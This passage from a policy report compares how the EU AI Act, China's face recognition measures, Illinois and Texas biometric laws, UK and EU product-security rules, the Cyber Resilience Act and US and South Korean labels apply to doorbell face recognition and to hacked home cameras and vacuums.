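The Act also classes "remote biometric identification" as high-risk, defining it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A doorbell that names visitors appears to fit that definition, but a phone that unlocks for its owner does not. The maker of a high-risk system must assess its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and register the product.

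These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for this category. Until then, visitors to European homes will get little protection from the high-risk rules.

Even then, the Act will not give bystanders a right to refuse. It also exempts people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a user. The Act could instead help bystanders through requirements on makers, such as testing how often a camera gives a stranger the wrong name.

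### China's face recognition measures

China's Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation must have a specific purpose and sufficient need for using face recognition. When it relies on consent, that consent must be separate from general terms and easy to withdraw. For children under 14, the organisation needs a parent's agreement.

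The measures also require face data to stay inside the recognition device, and the operator may send it over the internet only if the law provides for this or the person gives separate consent. A system like Ring's, which stores visitors' templates in the cloud, would need each visitor's consent. An organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people has to register with the authorities within 30 working days. The measures do not apply to research and algorithm training, so they do not restrict one of the uses that troubled people most in the American cases.

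China's main privacy law exempts people handling information for personal or family affairs, much as the GDPR does. But neighbours have another remedy in the Civil Code. In a Shanghai case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model for other judges, a resident had put a doorbell with face recognition on his front door. It faced the bedrooms and balconies of the building opposite, less than 20 metres away. The court ordered him to remove it but refused the neighbour's claim for damages because there was no proof of loss.

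Chinese regulators can fine companies, and individuals and public prosecutors can sue. These powers restrain the state less than they restrain companies. Public security is a lawful reason for cameras in public places, and the police ministry helped to write the measures.

### Which rules have changed a product

| Law | Does it protect a bystander? | Who can enforce it? | Known effect on home cameras |
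|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | Yes, against companies that take a template or voiceprint | The person affected | Ring and Google do not offer visitor recognition there |
| Texas law | Yes, against companies with a commercial purpose | The attorney general | Ring does not offer Familiar Faces there |
| GDPR and its UK version | Yes, against companies; against owners if the camera covers public space | Regulators and the person affected | Ring prompts UK owners to get consent where required |
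| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through duties on makers | National authorities | None documented |
| China's 2025 measures | Yes, against organisations | Regulators; courts under wider privacy law | None documented, though a court had earlier ordered one doorbell's removal |

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has had the clearest effect. Both large doorbell makers keep their face recognition features out of the state, though no court ordered them to. BIPA has also changed products other than doorbells. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over photo tagging, then announced in November 2021 that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's face templates.

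Texas law requires much the same thing as Illinois law, and Ring treats the two states alike. According to Baird Holm, Google tells customers that its feature is unavailable in Illinois but doesn't mention Texas. If Google does offer it in Texas, the most likely explanation is that companies worry more about thousands of private claims than about one attorney general, even one who has already won $1.375 billion from Google, though two companies are too few to confirm this.

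The withdrawals also support part of the plaintiffs' case. Sigwalt's lawyers argue that Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" and chooses not to elsewhere. Ring can comply by switching the feature off, but it has not shown that it can run the feature and get every visitor's consent.

### Objections to requiring consent

The most common complaint about BIPA is the cost of litigation. Many of the early defendants were ordinary employers that used fingerprint time clocks, and a restaurant chain facing a $17 billion claim may settle regardless of the claim's merits. The people whose data was collected often receive modest sums. In the Facebook settlement, claimants received roughly $400 each, while the lawyers shared almost $100 million in fees.

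The 2024 amendment addresses much of this, since damages no longer multiply with every scan. Leaving enforcement to the state would cut costs further, but Texas, which does so, brought no cases in the first 13 years of its law. A compromise would let individuals sue only after giving the company a chance to delete their data. That would suit a courier who wants their data deleted, but a company could ignore the law until somebody noticed.

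Makers can also argue that strict rules deprive households of a security feature. A parent may want to know that the person at the door is a violent former partner, and a blind person may rely on hearing a visitor's name. Sigwalt's lawyers go too far when they claim that face recognition on Ring cameras has "no clear benefit".

Still, owners in Illinois lose only the visitor's name. Their cameras record the same video and can still report that a person is at the door. Nobody has published a comparison of burglary or assault rates in homes with and without face recognition, so its effect on safety is unknown. Makers could also offer much of the benefit with less data if their cameras recognised only people who had enrolled themselves, compared faces on the device and immediately discarded everyone else's template.

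A third objection is that consent achieves little because people don't read what they agree to. Owners accept long terms of service without opening them, and a courier with 100 deliveries a day will not read 100 privacy notices. Legal Examiner's *Privacy Rights Lawsuits Target AI Facial Recognition in Ring, Nest Doorbell Cameras*, from a legal-marketing site, says it is unsettled whether the homeowner, the manufacturer or the cloud provider should ask for consent.

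This objection is partly wrong for doorbells, because the Illinois rule bars a company from making the template without a signature. A courier who reads and signs nothing is therefore still protected. Where consent is impractical to get, the rule acts as a ban, which is presumably why the makers withdrew.

The objection is more serious where one party can collect signatures in bulk. A delivery company could put a release for doorbell face recognition into its drivers' contracts, and most drivers would sign because they need the job. European regulators generally doubt that an employee's consent to an employer is freely given, but BIPA expressly allows an employer to make a release a condition of employment. A court would have to decide whether a release obtained by a delivery company could also cover a doorbell maker.

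## Security rules for makers of connected products

A company can get every consent the law requires and still leave its recordings accessible to strangers. Product security rules address this risk by setting requirements for the device, and sometimes for the cloud service it uses, regardless of whose face or voice the device records. Where the table gives two limits for a fine, the higher one applies.

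| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they regulate access to the maker's cloud? | Who checks before sale? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security regime | In force since 29 April 2024 | No | The maker | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
| EU radio equipment rules | In force since 1 August 2025 | No | The maker, or an outside body if the maker doesn't fully apply recognised standards | Each member state decides |
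| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026; most others start on 11 December 2027 | Yes, if the device needs the cloud to work | The maker, or an outside body for some products | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary; new administrator chosen in April 2026 | Yes | An accredited laboratory, for makers that apply | None for products without the label |

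### A shared standard and the UK's three requirements

Several schemes draw on ETSI EN 303 645, a standard for consumer IoT devices from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Singapore and Finland, for example, base security labels on it. The standard groups its security provisions under 13 headings. The first three are no universal default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, and software updates. Others include encrypted communication and easy deletion of personal data. The standard covers the device and how it communicates with the maker's services, but not the services themselves.

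The UK made a version of the first three headings compulsory. According to the official guidance, *Regulations*, the law bans universal default and easily guessable passwords. Each device's password must be unique or chosen by the user, and unique passwords can't come from a simple counter, such as "camera001", "camera002" and so on. Makers must also publish how to report security issues and how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period for updates and no deadline for fixing a flaw.

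The maker declares in a statement of compliance that its product meets the security rules. No third party has to test the product, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Retailers must check that the statement exists. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it.

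### The EU's radio equipment rules

The EU added cybersecurity to its existing rules for radio equipment, which already covered devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Internet-connected devices must not harm networks and must protect personal data and privacy. Those that handle payments must also guard against fraud. The EU postponed the new requirements by a year, to August 2025, to allow time for standards, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025). Authorities can ban the sale of products that break the rules.

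A maker can declare its own compliance if it fully applies the relevant parts of EN 18031, a series of three standards that the EU has recognised with some restrictions (Van Bocxlaer, *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, 2025). Under one restriction, if a device lets its owner go without a password, the maker can't rely on the standard for the related requirement and needs an outside assessment. The EU plans to repeal these rules as the Cyber Resilience Act takes over (Product Compliance Institute, *Cybersecurity*, 2025).

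### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also protect stored and transmitted data, prevent unauthorised access and record who opens or changes data, although users can opt out of that logging.

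Another requirement directly addresses privacy by allowing a product to process only the data it needs for its intended purpose. But the maker defines that purpose, so a company that advertises a doorbell as recognising visitors could argue that the doorbell needs their facial data.

Makers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The support period must reflect how long people will probably keep the product, so a door lock may need more than five years. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

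A maker can assess an ordinary product, such as a robot vacuum, against the Act's requirements without outside help. Stricter rules apply to "important" products, which include security cameras, smart locks, baby monitors, voice assistants, fingerprint readers and many health wearables. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they fully apply recognised European standards or an approved certification scheme. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

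Those standards are arriving late. ETSI put 17 drafts up for approval in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). Makers can't rely on a standard to prove compliance until the EU also cites it in its Official Journal.

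Makers must already report severe security incidents, and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported in September that the platform was live. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

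Suppose a camera maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone is using a flaw to watch customers. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these deadlines:

1. The maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.
2. It must send a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
3. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

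The maker must also inform affected customers. If it doesn't do so in time, the national response team can. This would considerably help camera owners, who have often had to learn about security breaches from journalists or researchers.

### The US label

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer wireless IoT products. An accredited laboratory would test the product and the cloud services it needs. Shoppers could scan a code to see how long the maker will provide updates.

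Neenan (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the programme, paused it in June 2025 over the Chinese business ties of UL Solutions, the lead administrator. CTIA Certification, one of the companies chosen to approve labels, withdrew that August, and UL Solutions stepped down in December. In April 2026, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace UL Solutions, but implementation was still unfinished (FCC, 2026).

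The US has no general federal ban on default passwords for home devices. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to either have a unique password or make the user set a new one before first use.

### South Korea's voluntary certificate

South Korea has certified the security of IoT devices since 2018, but few makers take part. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea’s quiet privacy risk*, reports that only 13 of about 3,000 domestic makers applied in the first half of 2025. Chinese companies make nearly 80% of the internet-connected cameras sold in the country, and none of them had the certificate.

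Certification costs between 60 million and 200 million won (about $40,600 to $135,400). The lower figure adds about $4 per camera for a maker that sells 10,000 cameras, and about $41 for one that sells 1,000. An extra $41 could make an inexpensive camera hard to sell against uncertified rivals.

Experts also doubt that a certificate would stop hackers. Kim Yong-dae, a security professor at the university KAIST, told Jo that the government needs to find out "why certification is neither attractive nor effective" and should reassess whether the standards are strict enough. He also warned that a break-in at a cloud server can expose a lot of footage at once. Overseas companies often run those servers, which makes them harder for Korean authorities to supervise.

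In December 2025, a week after police announced the arrests over 120,000 hacked cameras, the government said it would also oversee hacking prevention and incident response. It is also preparing a law to require certified cameras in places such as gyms, swimming pools, hospitals and postpartum care centres. The law would protect people in some very private settings but wouldn't cover the cameras people buy for their own homes.

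### A guessable password

Applying these rules to past break-ins requires interpretation and doesn't show that any company broke the law. The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements were not yet in force, and some of the devices may never have been sold in Europe.

The UK has the clearest rule on passwords. If the hacked South Korean cameras all came with the same factory password, selling them in the UK would have been illegal. An inspector could have checked for this cheaply by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords, but the law requires only the maker to check before sale.

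If the owners had chosen "1111" themselves, the cameras could have complied with UK law, which accepts passwords that users set. South Korea's proposal to stop a home camera from working until the owner sets a complex password would be more useful in that case. The Cyber Resilience Act requires secure default settings and suitable access controls but doesn't mention passwords, so its effect on them will depend largely on the new standards.

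A weak password can also expose a camera owner's cloud account. The Cyber Resilience Act would cover the login to that account if the owner needs it to view the camera's footage. The maker could check the camera and cloud logins itself if it fully applied recognised standards. Otherwise, it would need a notified body to check them.

### A cloud that fails to check permissions

UK law would have done little about the flaws in the cloud systems for DJI and Shark vacuums, which let one customer's credential access other people's devices. The credentials were genuine, and none of the three UK requirements limits what a credential can access. The EU's radio rules might have covered the Shark software that ran system commands sent from the cloud, but not the permission settings in the company's cloud account.

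The Cyber Resilience Act would cover those settings. It lists cloud functions for controlling smart-home devices remotely as an example of what it regulates, and its duty to prevent unauthorised access applies to them. The Act excludes cloud services that the maker did not design, and SharkNinja used a broker on Amazon Web Services. But SharkNinja wrote the permission rules itself, so the most natural reading is that the company would be responsible for them.

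The Act does not cover a maker's whole computer network. Intruders reached Verkada's cameras through a server that the company's support staff used. If the cameras could work without that server, the security requirements for products might not apply to the server. Verkada would probably still have to report the break-in as a severe incident, because it exposed customers' video.

Nobody outside the company would have to check a vacuum's cloud service before the vacuum goes on sale. A maker that assesses its own product could easily miss a fault in account permissions, and so could a notified body that tests only one device. Testing with two customer accounts would be more informative than a certificate for the device alone.

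### A flaw left unpatched after a report

SharkNinja took 141 days to fix the flaw after a researcher reported it. In the UK, a maker must publish a contact for such reports and say when the researcher can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates. A company could meet these requirements without fixing the flaw. ETSI EN 303 645 notes that makers conventionally fix software flaws within 90 days, but this deadline isn't binding.

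The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix security flaws "without delay", taking the risk into account. It doesn't set a deadline in days, so companies and regulators will probably argue over how long is reasonable. The duty extends to the cloud services a device needs, so it would cover faulty permission rules like SharkNinja's.

The 24-hour reporting deadline probably wouldn't have applied. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, and the researcher took control only of vacuums he owned. A maker that keeps poor records could also avoid reporting because it never learns of an attack. The logging requirement should make that harder from 2027, at least for new products. Researchers can already report vulnerabilities to ENISA or a national response team, so an authority can find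 out even if the maker doesn't report them.

The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities may put more pressure on makers than the reporting rules do, because a company losing sales has a much stronger reason to hurry than one that only has to update a researcher. If the ban had applied in March 2026, SharkNinja might have had to stop putting affected vacuums on the EU market until it fixed the flaw. Before a product is sold, an assessor can check whether the company has a process for handling reports of flaws, but not how quickly it will respond to a flaw that nobody has found yet.

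### Evidence of compliance

There is little public evidence so far that these rules have made devices safer. In 2025–26, OPSS assessed more than 100 connected products, including smart locks, thermostats and robots, and checked the vulnerability disclosure policies of more than 200 makers. It said this work was building evidence for future enforcement and establishing a baseline, but didn't report how many products passed. In the same report, OPSS did give results for safety glass manufacturers, all 28 of which initially failed to provide compliant declarations.

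Formal enforcement also looks limited. OPSS's list of actions from October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none for connected-product security. Makers may have corrected problems after informal advice, but outsiders can't measure this.

The share of consumer IoT makers with a public policy for receiving vulnerability reports was already rising before the UK rules took effect, from about 10% in 2018 to about 27% in 2022, according to surveys by the IoT Security Foundation. The rules therefore can't explain all of the increase, although some companies may have been preparing for them. A policy is also a weak measure of security, since SharkNinja acknowledged the researcher's report after 11 days but took months to fix the fault.

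No comparable measurements of default passwords from before and after the UK ban appear to exist. Regulators could produce them by buying the same types of camera every year and publishing the share with a shared or guessable password. The Cyber Resilience Act provides for something similar by requiring authorities to carry out coordinated inspections and allowing them to buy products under a cover identity. By September 2028, ENISA must also submit its first trend analysis, based on makers' reports, to the Cooperation Group, where EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity.

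### What makers say about the cost

In 2023, Siemens, Ericsson, Bosch and other manufacturers warned that a shortage of independent assessors could delay products and disrupt supply chains. That concern looks more reasonable now that the standards are late, because camera and lock makers without a recognised standard to follow will need an independent assessor, known as a notified body. Under the Act, member states must try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the main rules start.

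The European Commission estimated in 2022 that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost about €29 billion in total, and that the Act could save €180 billion to €290 billion a year by reducing security incidents. Even a tenth of the lower figure would exceed the cost within two years. But the Commission was assessing its own proposal, and the savings depend on how many attacks the rules prevent, which nobody can yet measure.

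Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. The Act gives them lower assessment fees and simpler paperwork, and they can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. They still have to meet the security requirements, which is sensible because a hacked bedroom camera does the same harm whatever the size of the company that made it.

The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026, with examples and flowcharts, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance may reduce some of the legal costs. It isn't binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow it.

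### Devices already sold

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including its product requirements, won't apply to the millions of cameras, locks and speakers put on the market before 11 December 2027, unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. A camera bought in November 2027 could be used for ten years without the Act requiring its maker to fix a security flaw. Security updates don't normally count as a substantial modification, but adding face recognition to an old camera might, if it changed the camera's purpose or created new security risks.

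The reporting duties also apply to older devices. Even if a maker has no plans to repair a camera from 2022, it must report any attack it learns of and tell affected customers, who could then unplug the camera.

Newer products will eventually lose support too. Makers must keep each security update available for at least ten years, but they don't have to write new ones after the support period ends. Where technically feasible, the device must notify its owner that support has ended. If a maker is about to close, it must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but no other company has to take over the updates.
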